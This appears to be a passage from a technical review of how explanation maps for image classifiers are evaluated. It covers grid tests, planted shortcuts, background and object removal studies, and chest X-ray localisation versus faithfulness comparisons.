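These scores come closer to measuring faithfulness than overlap with a box in a natural photograph does. In a grid, the water in a duck photograph is in the same cell as the duck, so a map that marks the water isn't penalised. The experimenters choose the neighbouring photographs at random, so they don't predict "duck" the way a duck's usual surroundings would. A method that draws the same map for every class averages 25% over the four cells, because its four shares must add up to 100%. On ImageNet boxes, by contrast, the centred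 rectangle of Dabkowski and Gal beat CAM.

With a grid, we still can't be sure which cells the network used. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog, in which features of the second dog affected the score for the first. A map that marks both dogs may be faithful, but it loses points. They devised a stricter test, DiFull, in which the network processes each photograph separately and classifies each with its own final scoring step. No photograph can affect another's class score, so when a map explains the score for one photograph, any value it puts on the other cells is an error. They also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class.

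Each test used 2,000 maps per method, computed on two networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. Grad-CAM located the right cell well in the ordinary grid but did worse in DiFull, because it marked both photographs of the repeated class. It applies the same weights at every position, so two identical photographs would get identical values and the score could not exceed 50%.

Gradient-based methods showed the opposite pattern. In the ordinary grid, their maps of input pixels were almost as likely to mark the wrong cells as the right one, but in DiFull they were nearly perfect. The gradient with respect to a disconnected photograph is exactly zero, so these methods can't fail the test. A good DiFull score rules out one kind of error but doesn't show that the map is right. As Rao and colleagues acknowledge, the test can't assess how value is distributed within the correct cell.

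The ordinary grid score also depends partly on which layer a method explains. Grad-CAM usually explains only the steps after the last feature maps, while gradient methods explain the whole network. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the last feature maps too, it located cells about as well as Grad-CAM. Heavily blurring its pixel-level maps also raised its score, enough to beat Grad-CAM on VGG11. But in DiFull, the blur spread some value into cells that the network could not have used.

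DiFull is an unusual way to run a network, so Rao and colleagues also tested DiPart, which processes the grid as one image but still scores each cell separately. Neighbouring photographs can then affect each other only near their borders. DiPart's results closely matched DiFull's, and the follow-up *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) found the same on the larger networks VGG19 and ResNet152.

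### Whether a map exposes a planted shortcut

A map that passes these tests may still be little help to someone who doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. Each of these shortcuts appeared with only one class; for example, the tag marked hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

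To confirm that a model used a shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model spurious if more than 85% of those images switched to the shortcut's class. They called a model normal only if fewer than 10% switched, for every shortcut and class. They then compared the maps with an ideal map that marked only the shortcut, using a similarity measure that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The table gives the results for images with the tag.

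| Method | Hands, spurious model | Hands, normal model | Dogs, spurious model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The spurious models' maps marked the tag, but so did the maps of normal models that did not use it. For the plain gradient on dogs, the normal model's maps matched the tag better than the spurious model's. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

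Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for deployment. Only some participants knew that the model might use a shortcut. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, scores for how much the model relied on named concepts (TCAV), influential training images, or predictions alone. The table shows median ratings for the spurious model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

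| Information shown | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |

People who saw maps were more cautious than people who saw only predictions, but they did not reject the model, even when they knew it might use a shortcut. Only people who saw concept scores and knew about possible shortcuts rejected it.

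Adebayo and colleagues also argue, on weaker evidence, that maps fail to reveal a shortcut when the user has only images without it. On images without the tag, the similarity between spurious and normal models' maps was 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation, and they describe 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity. So the maps did differ, although maps from two normal models might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts effectively.

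More recent work strengthens the evidence for false alarms. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that a map had revealed that a classifier relied on a photographer's watermark. In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this kind of discovery by training networks to tell 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats. In a second, it appeared on half of each, and in a third it never appeared.

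The networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability that a network scores a random dog above a random cat, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class. But the maps barely differed between these networks and the others. All five methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whenever the watermark was present, whichever data the network had learned from. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance. Only 2% to 3% was explained by whether the watermark had predicted the class during training or had appeared equally on cats and dogs. A simple edge detector, which uses no classifier, also highlighted the watermark.

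Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly follow conspicuous features of the image. This is convincing for the networks trained on the balanced data, whose AUROC hardly changed across test sets. It is less certain for the networks trained without watermarks, because their AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half the images had a watermark. The watermark therefore did affect their output, and a faithful map might mark it. The study didn't test any CAM method, and Adebayo and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM.

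### How well the results carry over to real classifiers

Kim and colleagues suggest that a method's score on SMERF, where the images show white boxes on a black background, is a rough upper limit on how well it would do in practice. When they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, scores fell further, and for simple reasoning every method's worst score was well below 0.5.

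That supports their view, but synthetic images can also be harder than photographs in some ways. A 4 × 4 box may be smaller than one cell of a Grad-CAM map, so Grad-CAM can score badly because its grid is coarse. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) included very small objects to challenge such maps. They placed circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Every class had the same range of backgrounds, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy, so the evidence had to come from the shapes. But a network might recognise a triangle from one corner, and a faithful map would then lose points because the expected map covers the whole shape.

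Measuring each part's effect on the trained model avoids having to assume which parts it uses. FunnyBirds, an earlier dataset of artificial birds, lets researchers remove a beak or a wing without leaving a hole in the picture. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the image and $S_j$ one part, the part's true importance is the resulting fall in the model's output:

$$g_j = f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x} \setminus S_j)$$

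Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend this to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and report significant limitations in the nine explanation methods they tested. The formula still simplifies what the model does. If either the beak or the wing is enough for the model, removing only one doesn't change the output, so the formula gives both an importance of zero.

Researchers can be certain which evidence a model uses if they define the model's output themselves instead of training a network. One experiment in *ShapBPT* (2026) uses an ideal model whose output is the proportion of the object's pixels that are visible, so the right answer is known exactly. However, CAM methods can't be tested on this model because it has no feature maps. *ShapBPT* also acknowledges that it is less realistic than a deep network.

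The objection that these tests are unrealistic matters less when a method fails than when it succeeds. Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed with just one working ImageNet classifier that Grad-CAM can mark a region the network can't use. Their result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary networks, and it doesn't apply to networks that end in global average pooling, where Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map. A method's success on planted evidence is harder to generalise, because a classifier trained on natural photographs may combine many weak cues from the object and its context.

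## Removing the object or the background to see what the classifier used

Researchers can't choose the evidence that a classifier learns from natural photographs, but they can alter a photograph and check whether the prediction changes. They first score the classifier's explanation map against a human-drawn outline of the object, as in any localisation test. Then they corrupt, cover or replace either the object or everything around it and run the classifier again.

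If researchers remove a duck from a picture of it on water and the classifier still outputs "duck", the context alone is enough to produce that label. The classifier may still have used the duck when it was visible and relied on the water only when the duck was missing. Replacing the water while keeping the duck tests more directly whether the context mattered in the original picture, although the new background may add misleading evidence. To show that a good localisation score can hide reliance on context, researchers have to find both context use and explanation maps that locate the object well in the same classifier. Most of the studies below measured only context use.

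### Background swaps in 2020

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, fish and vehicle. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures. In one test set the new background came from the same class as the object, and in another it came from a random class. Both sets contain the same cut edges, so the difference in accuracy between them, the *background gap*, measures the effect of the background's class rather than the editing.

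The table compares two copies of ResNet-50, one trained on all of ImageNet and one trained only on the nine classes.

| Test images | Trained on ImageNet (%) | Trained on nine classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background gap | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Background with the object covered | 17.8 | 43.6 |

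The two networks were almost equally accurate on the original pictures, but the second depended much more on the background. Without the same-class set as a control, the first network would seem to lose 19.9 points because of the background, when only 6.0 of those points came from the background's class.

For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a classifier predict the background's class instead of the object's. They also estimate that standard classifiers need the background to classify about 35% of the pictures correctly. That estimate is probably too high, because it includes every picture that a classifier got right originally and wrong on a random background. Some of those errors may come from cutting out the object, or from a new background associated with the wrong class.

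Xiao and colleagues showed score maps for only two pictures, so their study demonstrates context use but not that well-placed maps can accompany it.

### Noise on the object and noise around it

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, measured both reliance and map placement. Their dataset, RIVAL10, contains about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with outlines of the objects. They added random noise either to the object or to the background, at seven strengths, and recorded each network's accuracy. If $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with a noisy object (the foreground), $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with a noisy background and $\bar{a}$ the average of the two, the *relative foreground sensitivity* is

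$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}$$

A positive value means that noise on the object reduced accuracy more than noise on the background did, and a negative value means the reverse. The denominator is the largest gap possible at the network's average accuracy, which allows comparisons between networks that tolerate noise to different degrees. For example, a network that scores 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object has an RFS of 0.5. One that scores 60% and 40% has the same 20-point gap but an RFS of 0.2.

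All the networks classified more than 90% of the unaltered test pictures correctly, and on average they were more sensitive to the object than to the background. ResNets with *adversarial training* (training on images altered to fool the network) had the lowest RFS. These networks and SimCLR, which learned its features without labels, lost the most accuracy when Moayeri and colleagues replaced the background with plain grey.

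Moayeri and colleagues then made Grad-CAM maps, kept the positions with values of at least 0.5 and measured their overlap with the object. Average overlap was similar across the networks, even though their RFS values differed widely. The adversarially trained ResNets had well-aligned maps despite the lowest RFS. Standard vision transformers, by contrast, generally had lower alignment, but in a comparison of individual classes they were highly sensitive to the object in every class. Four further measures of alignment did not separate the networks consistently either.

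So the two measures did not agree across models, and anyone who used the maps to choose the network that relied least on background could easily have chosen the wrong one. The adversarially trained ResNets are the best example here of networks that used context even though their maps were well placed. But the results are averages over many pictures, so they don't show that context mattered on the same pictures that had the best maps. A low RFS means only that a network relied on the object less than other networks did, not that it relied mainly on the background. Moayeri and colleagues tested only Grad-CAM, so another kind of map might have tracked RFS better.

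### Maps that led researchers to the context

The same maps were useful even when they missed the object. Moayeri and colleagues ranked the photographs by the map's average value on the object minus its average value on the background, and looked at the lowest-ranked ones. In pictures of ships the maps marked water and coasts, and in pictures of birds they marked branches and feeders. In the noise experiment, several networks were often more sensitive to background noise than to object noise in these two classes, which supports what the maps showed. A localisation test would have counted these maps as failures, but they appear to have correctly shown what the networks used.

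Clark and colleagues found that maps highlight a conspicuous watermark whether or not it predicted the class in training, so a map that falls on water is only a reason to suspect that the classifier uses water, and the suspicion needs to be tested. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) highlighted regions outside the object that seemed to matter to a ResNet-50 and then added noise to them. Accuracy fell by 41.5% for "band aid" with noise on the fingers, and by 46.2% for "space bar" with noise on the other keys. In all these cases the classifiers used the context and the maps highlighted it, so none of them is an example of a map that falls on the object while the classifier uses the context.

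### Classes that survive without their object

In *Hard ImageNet*, published later in 2022, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi studied 15 ImageNet classes with unusually strong context, including ski, snorkel, hockey puck and space bar. They chose each class because the five internal features that contributed most to it in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 all responded to something other than the object, so the results describe extreme cases rather than ImageNet as a whole.

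They removed the objects from the test photographs in three ways. They had retrained the final layers of two networks to choose among the 15 classes, and the table gives each network's accuracy. DeiT is a vision transformer.

| Test images | DeiT (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.8 | 94.3 |
| Object greyed out | 84.2 | 75.9 |
| Whole box around the object greyed out | 80.5 | 69.4 |
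| Box covered with neighbouring background | 81.2 | 67.4 |

Random guessing would be correct 6.7% of the time. Even before retraining, when DeiT had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, it named the missing object's class more than half the time under every kind of removal.

These results show that the context is often sufficient for classification. The noise test shows that it also mattered while the object was still visible. Noise on the background lowered accuracy more than noise on the object did, with RFS at two noise levels of −0.19 and −0.35 for DeiT and −0.18 and −0.27 for ResNet-50.

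On Hard ImageNet, the Grad-CAM maps had an average IoU of 20.9% for DeiT and 18.4% for ResNet-50, lower than on RIVAL10. The classifiers also relied heavily on context, so a localisation test would have correctly indicated a problem. However, the objects in these classes are small and often off-centre, which makes a high IoU harder to reach whatever the classifier uses. The usual cropping before classification can even remove the object entirely.

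Beyond these 15 classes, *Corner Cases* (2025) reports that background cues in ImageNet tend to be stronger when the object is small or far from the centre. This strengthens the concern about the *Score-CAM* localisation experiment, which left out pictures with large objects.

### Results on newer models

More recent models still rely on context. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP models. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with an image-editing network and inspected each result. With the object gone, six representative models still predicted its class, out of 1,000 possible classes, 13.3% of the time on average. Placing the object on a plain or noisy backdrop instead lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points, so the models relied mainly on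 the object but benefited from its usual surroundings.

They then pasted objects from other classes into the empty scenes and varied how badly the object and scene matched. For the distance between classes $i$ and $j$, they compared the weight vectors $u_i$ and $u_j$ that a classifier uses to score the two classes:

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

They rescaled this distance and averaged it over ten classifiers. Accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew, by 9 to 19 points between the best and worst matches, and it fell for all 35 models. But against some backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones, objects became easier to recognise as the mismatch grew. The steady decline also depends on how distance is defined, since distances taken from WordNet, a database of word meanings, produced a differently shaped curve.

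Bersch and colleagues also examined the internals of one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which collects information from image patches into a single token and uses that token to classify the picture. They worked out which class each patch supported. In some errors, many patches supported the pasted object's class, but the network predicted a different one. At the last layer, the patches moved closer to the object's class while the token moved away from it. The correct class was among the network's top five predictions in 98.7% of these errors.

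A heatmap of the patches' support for the object's class could therefore line up well with the object even though the final answer did not follow that support. This is a second case in which the evidence is in the right place but the output seems to depend on something else. It is weaker evidence about explanations than the RIVAL10 case, because Bersch and colleagues did not score the patches against the object's outline or test a standard explanation method. They also say the cause of these errors is still unknown.

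Models that answer questions about images show a similar dependence. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked five such models whether a named object was in a photograph. For each object, GPT-4 suggested things that often appear with it, such as a road with a fire hydrant, and a detector found photographs with and without those cues. The newest model, Qwen3.5-9B from February 2026, recognised objects in COCO photographs 96.9% of the time with the strongest cue and 86.4% without it. When the object was absent, the model wrongly reported it in 6.8% of photographs with the cue and 0.3% of those without. The other four models' recognition accuracy fell by 15 to 20 percentage points without the cue.

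Hosseini and colleagues chose the cue with the largest effect for each object, so the gaps are larger than a typical cue would produce, but they report that the gaps also exceed a random baseline. Telling the models to ignore misleading backgrounds did not remove the effect. The researchers did not score any maps, so the study shows only that the models use context.

### Evidence about the data or about another model

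Some evidence about context comes from the dataset rather than from the classifier that researchers want to explain. One example is the Cheng collection of 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients with three types of tumour. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that predicted the tumour type from information outside the tumour, including the surrounding anatomy and how the collection's creators selected representative slices.

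High accuracy on these scans is therefore poor evidence that a classifier has learned to recognise tumours, and a map that covers the tumour doesn't prove that it has. Classifiers could have used non-tumour features as a shortcut, but this case doesn't show that any classifier with well-placed maps did. Akter and colleagues say that their own experiment, which trained classifiers to produce more consistent maps, does not establish whether those classifiers used such features.

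*MinhwaNet* (Bae, 2026) tests its evidence map on a different model from the one it uses to sort Korean folk paintings into 16 genres. Symbols such as tigers and peonies recur across genres. Bae trained a detector on objects that experts had cropped from the paintings, then used it to map the evidence for those objects. The main genre model works from captions and a single summary of the whole image, so Bae could not delete individual patches from its input. Bae instead trained a simple genre predictor on the average of the patches' features and deleted patches from that predictor's input.

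Deleting the patches with the most object evidence first gave an area under the probability curve of 0.612, compared with 0.783 for random deletion (lower is better). The simple predictor's own gradient map did much better, at 0.302. With a slightly more complex predictor, the object map barely beat random deletion (0.691 against 0.718). Bae calls the map faithful, but these figures support only moderate faithfulness to the substitute predictors and are not direct evidence about the main model.

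The map's overlap with the experts' crops was also modest, with an average IoU of 0.113 compared with 0.087 for a shuffled map. Objects alone don't determine the genre. A classifier given only a list of the objects in each painting scored 0.549 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each genre equal weight, while the main model scored 0.886. Bae concludes that genre depends on how a painter arranges and renders the symbols. That is plausible, but the list came from written descriptions and may have left out information visible in the paintings. *MinhwaNet* doesn't show by intervention what the main model used outside the objects.

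### The objection that edited images are unnatural

The artefacts that affect perturbation tests can also affect these experiments. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their edited images fall outside the training distribution. This matters most when accuracy drops, because the editing itself may have confused the classifier. It matters less for their main result, that accuracy stayed high, because unnatural images would normally lower accuracy.

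Editing can also leave clues. A grey shape with the outline of a snorkel still looks like a snorkel, which may be why covering the whole box reduced accuracy further. Covering the box removes the shape but still indicates the object's size and position.

The best way to control for the effects of editing is to compare two edited images instead of an edited image with an original, as Xiao and colleagues did with backgrounds from the same class. A token-dropping experiment by Hosseini and colleagues shows why. They deleted the parts of the input that covered an object and asked models whether the object was there. Without the context cue, Qwen2-VL wrongly reported the object in 15.1% of the edited COCO photographs, compared with 1.8% of photographs that had never contained it. Hosseini and colleagues think the unfamiliar input probably caused the increase. But with the cue present, the rate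 for edited photographs was 35.3%, and editing can't easily explain that 20-point difference because both sets had parts deleted. The model also reported objects in 5.5% of completely black images, so some of its errors don't depend on visual context.

Bersch and colleagues took similar precautions. Accuracy on isolated objects varied little between black, white and noisy backdrops, so no particular backdrop caused the loss. Accuracy also still declined with mismatch after they controlled for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample, for visible edges where they had pasted it. They could not fully separate a mismatch in meaning from a visual mismatch, such as lighting that doesn't suit the scene.

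Different edits can still lead to conflicting conclusions about the same network. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri and colleagues retrained the final layer of ResNet-50 on a balanced mix of photographs with strong and weak context. The network's accuracy with the object greyed out fell from 75.9% to 73.5%, which suggests that it relied less on context. But its RFS at the lower noise level fell from −0.18 to −0.27, which suggests the opposite.

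Researchers can avoid editing images by finding suitable photographs. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) introduced a collection of real photographs that show a context cue without the object. A classifier that ignored the cue would give the object's class a lower probability on these photographs than on photographs of the object. Such cues heavily influenced every classifier trained only on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet. Real photographs avoid artificial holes and edges, but they give researchers less control. A photograph of a fire hydrant on a street and one of a hydrant in a warehouse may also differ in lighting, viewpoint and the size of the hydrant, so part of a difference in accuracy may come from those differences instead of the missing street.

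## Scoring the same maps for overlap and for faithfulness

Low overlap on a medical scan is hard to interpret. Saporta and colleagues (2022) found that all seven explanation methods they tested located abnormalities on chest X-rays worse than radiologists did. One classifier detected support devices, such as tubes, almost perfectly (AUROC 0.969), but its Grad-CAM maps had an average IoU of only 0.163 with them. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the model or the map causes such a failure.

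A faithfulness test on the same maps can help to separate localisation accuracy from faithfulness. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, ran overlap and faithfulness tests on three classifiers: DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network. The paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026 with no sign of peer review, so its numbers need independent confirmation, though it reports many results that count against its own method.

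The classifiers trained on ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Software took the labels from radiologists' reports, and they cover 14 findings, such as effusion (fluid around the lungs). Radiologists also drew 984 boxes for eight of these findings, but the classifiers never trained on the boxes. Qiu trained each network three times from different random starting points.

### Boxes of the same size in another place

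Organs appear in roughly the same place in every chest X-ray, so a box can overlap a finding without any evidence from the image. The centre baseline of Choe and colleagues tests for this with one map for the whole dataset. A stricter test, the *position-null control*, keeps the width and height of each predicted box but places it without reference to the map. Qiu tried a shifted position, a random position and the centre of the image, and compared the map's box with whichever of these scored best for each finding. Both boxes are the same size, so only their position can explain a difference in score.

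Only cases in which one box passes and the other fails help compare the map with the control. If the map's position were no better than the control's, each such case would be equally likely to favour either. For nodules, between seven and ten cases in each training run favoured Grad-CAM, and none favoured the control. With equal odds, the chance of a 7–0 result in either direction is 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.016. Only 13% of the nodule boxes passed, so maps with a very low score can still carry information about position.

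The opposite happened with enlarged hearts. On a looser measure, which divides the shared area by the area of the predicted box alone, a control for CAM passed every time. Qiu therefore excluded enlarged hearts and counted how many of the other seven findings each map won in all three training runs, after correcting for the number of tests. The table shows results for DenseNet-121 at a required IoU of 0.1, much lower than the usual 0.5. PACE is Qiu's own method.

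| | CAM | Grad-CAM | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation accuracy, averaged over eight findings | 0.484 | 0.533 | 0.598 |
| Best position-null control | 0.371 | 0.363 | 0.325 |
| Findings on which the map beat its control | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

A misplaced box of the same size scored about three quarters as high as CAM. Across all three networks and both overlap measures, CAM and Grad-CAM scored higher than their controls on only two to four of the seven findings.

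The test might be too hard. To check, Qiu used CheXlocalize, the collection that Saporta and colleagues released, in which two groups of radiologists outlined the same findings. Qiu treated one group's outlines as predictions and the other's as correct answers. The radiologists beat their own controls on four to seven of the seven or eight findings, depending on which group made the predictions, how Qiu converted the outlines to boxes and which overlap measure was used. CAM and Grad-CAM beat their controls on two or three. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, because it includes only findings that both groups had marked.

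Beating these controls still doesn't prove that a map follows the evidence in each image. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) describes a DenseNet that detects pneumothorax, or air around a lung. In 15 of its 18 confident correct detections, the Grad-CAM map focused on the upper right lung. The maps for all eight confident false alarms looked the same. The numbers are small and the comparison was by eye. A localisation test would have missed this problem, because radiologists draw no box where there is no finding. If pneumothorax usually occurred in that part of the lung, a map that always marked that part could also beat a shifted, random or centred box. A control fixed at each finding's usual position would be harder to beat.

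### A map with information the classifier never had

PACE multiplies two maps. One is the CAM for the finding. The other is an anomaly map from a separate network, which learned from X-rays without any disease labels. That network turns each patch of an X-ray $x$ into a list of numbers $f_i(x)$, where $i$ is the patch's position. The anomaly score is the distance to the most similar patch at the same position in a reference set $\mathcal{R}$ of 1,000 other X-rays:

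$$A(i) = \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \lVert f_i(x) - f_i(r) \rVert_2$$

Qiu rescales both maps to run from 0 to 1, written $\widetilde{M}_c$ and $\widetilde{A}$, and multiplies them position by position:

$$M_c^{\mathrm{PACE}} = \widetilde{M}_c \odot \widetilde{A}$$

Suppose the CAM gives one cell 1.0 and another 0.6, while the anomaly map gives them 0.3 and 0.9. The products are 0.30 and 0.54, so the peak moves to the second cell, even though the first provided more evidence for the classifier's prediction. Multiplying the maps may well help to find the disease, because abnormal tissue tends to look unusual. But the anomaly map is not an input to the classifier, so its values had no effect on the prediction.

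The anomaly map did well even without the CAM. Its average localisation accuracy was 0.504, compared with 0.484 for CAM and 0.533 for Grad-CAM. It is the same map for every finding and every classifier, so it can't explain why any classifier reached its answer.

The result depended heavily on which network produced the anomaly map. The map from a network trained on ordinary photographs scored 0.141. Its boxes scored much higher, 0.362, when Qiu moved them to the centre of the image.

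### Overlap and occlusion rank the maps differently

Qiu measured faithfulness with an occlusion test, covering one cell of a 16 × 16 grid at a time with the image's average grey. The faithfulness score is the rank correlation between each map and the resulting changes in the class score. Localisation accuracy in the next table is the share of all 984 boxes that passed, so it differs slightly from the averages over findings given above.

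| Map | Localisation, DenseNet-121 | Occlusion correlation, DenseNet-121 | Occlusion correlation, ResNet-50 | Occlusion correlation, ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 0.636 | 0.154 | 0.105 | 0.145 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.569 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.177 |
| CAM | 0.527 | 0.223 | 0.160 | 0.192 |

The two measures ranked the maps in opposite orders. The occlusion ranking was the same on all three networks and on CheXlocalize, where CAM scored 0.238, Grad-CAM 0.197 and PACE 0.139. Qiu concludes that PACE locates findings but does not explain the model.

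All these correlations are low. A rank correlation of 0.223 means one ordering accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Selvaraju and colleagues found similarly weak correlations on photographs, although Grad-CAM scored higher than CAM on those images.

The difference between CAM's and Grad-CAM's scores probably comes mostly from how Qiu draws the boxes. On networks like Qiu's, which end in global average pooling, the two maps should differ only in scale and in Grad-CAM's removal of negative values. That removal changes the box because Qiu sets the threshold at half of the map's range. If a CAM runs from −4 to 4, the threshold is 0 and every positive cell is kept. The corresponding Grad-CAM runs from 0 to 4 and keeps only the cells above 2, which gives a smaller box. When Qiu adjusted the thresholds so that the boxes were about the same size, CAM scored 0.586 and Grad-CAM 0.578,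 so the disagreement that still needs explaining is between PACE and the other two.

### The overlap ranking changes with the box

The next table shows DenseNet-121's results at two IoU thresholds. Relative area is the median size of the predicted box divided by that of the human-drawn box.

| Map | Extraction threshold | Relative area | Accuracy at IoU 0.1 | Accuracy at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
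| CAM | 0.50 | 5.92 | 0.527 | 0.141 |
| CAM | 0.75 | 1.45 | 0.586 | 0.059 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.50 | 2.80 | 0.569 | 0.123 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 1.36 | 0.578 | 0.053 |
| PACE | 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.636 | 0.097 |

When every threshold is 0.50, the methods rank CAM, Grad-CAM, PACE at IoU 0.5, the same order as under occlusion. A researcher who used this standard IoU requirement would have seen no conflict between overlap and faithfulness. When the boxes are similar in size, however, PACE leads at both IoU levels.

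The agreement at IoU 0.5 does not show that the stricter test measures faithfulness. Raising CAM's threshold from 0.50 to 0.75 cuts its accuracy at IoU 0.5 from 0.141 to 0.059 without changing the map or its correlation with occlusion. PACE's deficit at IoU 0.5 was also too small to be statistically significant in most of the comparisons.

PACE's accuracy depends even more on how a thresholded map becomes a box. Qiu normally draws the box around the largest connected region. Drawing it around the region that contains the map's peak lowers PACE's accuracy at IoU 0.1 from 0.636 to 0.420, and drawing one box around all the regions gives 0.440. The choice of rule therefore changes PACE's accuracy by up to 0.216, compared with 0.021 for CAM and 0.012 for Grad-CAM. PACE's maps have several separate bright areas, so a box around all of them is typically 4.7 times as large as a box around the largest.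 PACE has the lowest faithfulness, and under either alternative rule it also has the worst overlap.

Qiu also chose PACE's threshold, box rule, separate network and method of combining the maps using scores on the same 984 boxes. ChestX-ray14 has no other boxes. Qiu later divided the patients into two halves, repeated the selection on one and tested on the other. This selected the same settings, and PACE still beat both alternatives at IoU 0.1. But Qiu had already seen results for all these patients, and describes this as a test of stability, not confirmation.

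### Attention maps in medical question answering

Qiu's occlusion test follows up a study of models that answer written questions about chest X-rays. These models assign attention weights to image patches as they write, and developers often display the weights as a heatmap. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, compared such maps with radiologists' boxes and with the effects of covering each patch. They tested three versions of MedGemma-4B, a medical model: the original, one fine-tuned in five layers and one fine-tuned in all 34.

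The original model's attention covered the radiologists' boxes less well (0.037) than boxes the researchers had moved elsewhere (0.042 to 0.052). The rank correlation between attention and occlusion effects was −0.098 for the original model, −0.050 and −0.168 for the fine-tuned versions, and −0.117 for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model. Patches that received more attention therefore tended, very slightly, to matter less to the answer. On a second dataset, however, the correlations for the three MedGemma versions were positive (0.053 to 0.061). It is therefore safer to conclude that attention hardly tracked the evidence than that it reliably pointed away from it.

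A positive correlation can be misleading too. LLaVA-RAD, another medical model, scored 0.137, but 99.1% of its answers were the same when it received only the text. Covering patches had almost no effect on it, and a rank correlation doesn't reflect how small the effects are.

In these models, too, overlap improved without a clear gain in faithfulness. Full fine-tuning raised the attention map's hit rate in the pointing game from 7.2% to 42.9%, but the correlation with occlusion went from −0.098 to −0.168. When Sadanandan and Behzadan ignored the direction of each change and used only its size, fine-tuning barely moved the correlation, from −0.263 to −0.253. The two measures came from different collections of X-rays, and fine-tuning changed the model as well as the map, so this is a looser comparison than Qiu's.

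Sadanandan and Behzadan also made Grad-CAM maps for two ordinary X-ray classifiers as positive controls. The DenseNet's maps had a hit rate of 37.5%, with 20.9% of their value inside the radiologists' outlines. The fully fine-tuned MedGemma's attention maps scored slightly higher on both measures, at 42.9% and 21.4%. The control classifiers' maps beat shuffled maps on every overlap measure, but one could not have detected a problem with MedGemma's attention from the raw overlap scores alone.

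The Qiu preprint misreads 0.209 as the DenseNet control's rank correlation with occlusion and presents its own 0.205 as a reproduction. That 0.209 is the share of the map's value inside the outlines in the original study, which reports no rank correlation for the control classifiers. Qiu's 0.205 is still useful because it supplies that missing control, though on different X-rays. It suggests that the occlusion test can produce clearly positive correlations for conventional classifiers.

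A model may use the right part of the image even if its attention maps are poor or unavailable. Sadanandan and Behzadan could not extract attention from CheXagent, a specialist X-ray model, so they covered the radiologists' box and compared the effect with that of covering a random region of the same size. Covering the box had a much larger effect on one dataset, but there was no clear difference on another.

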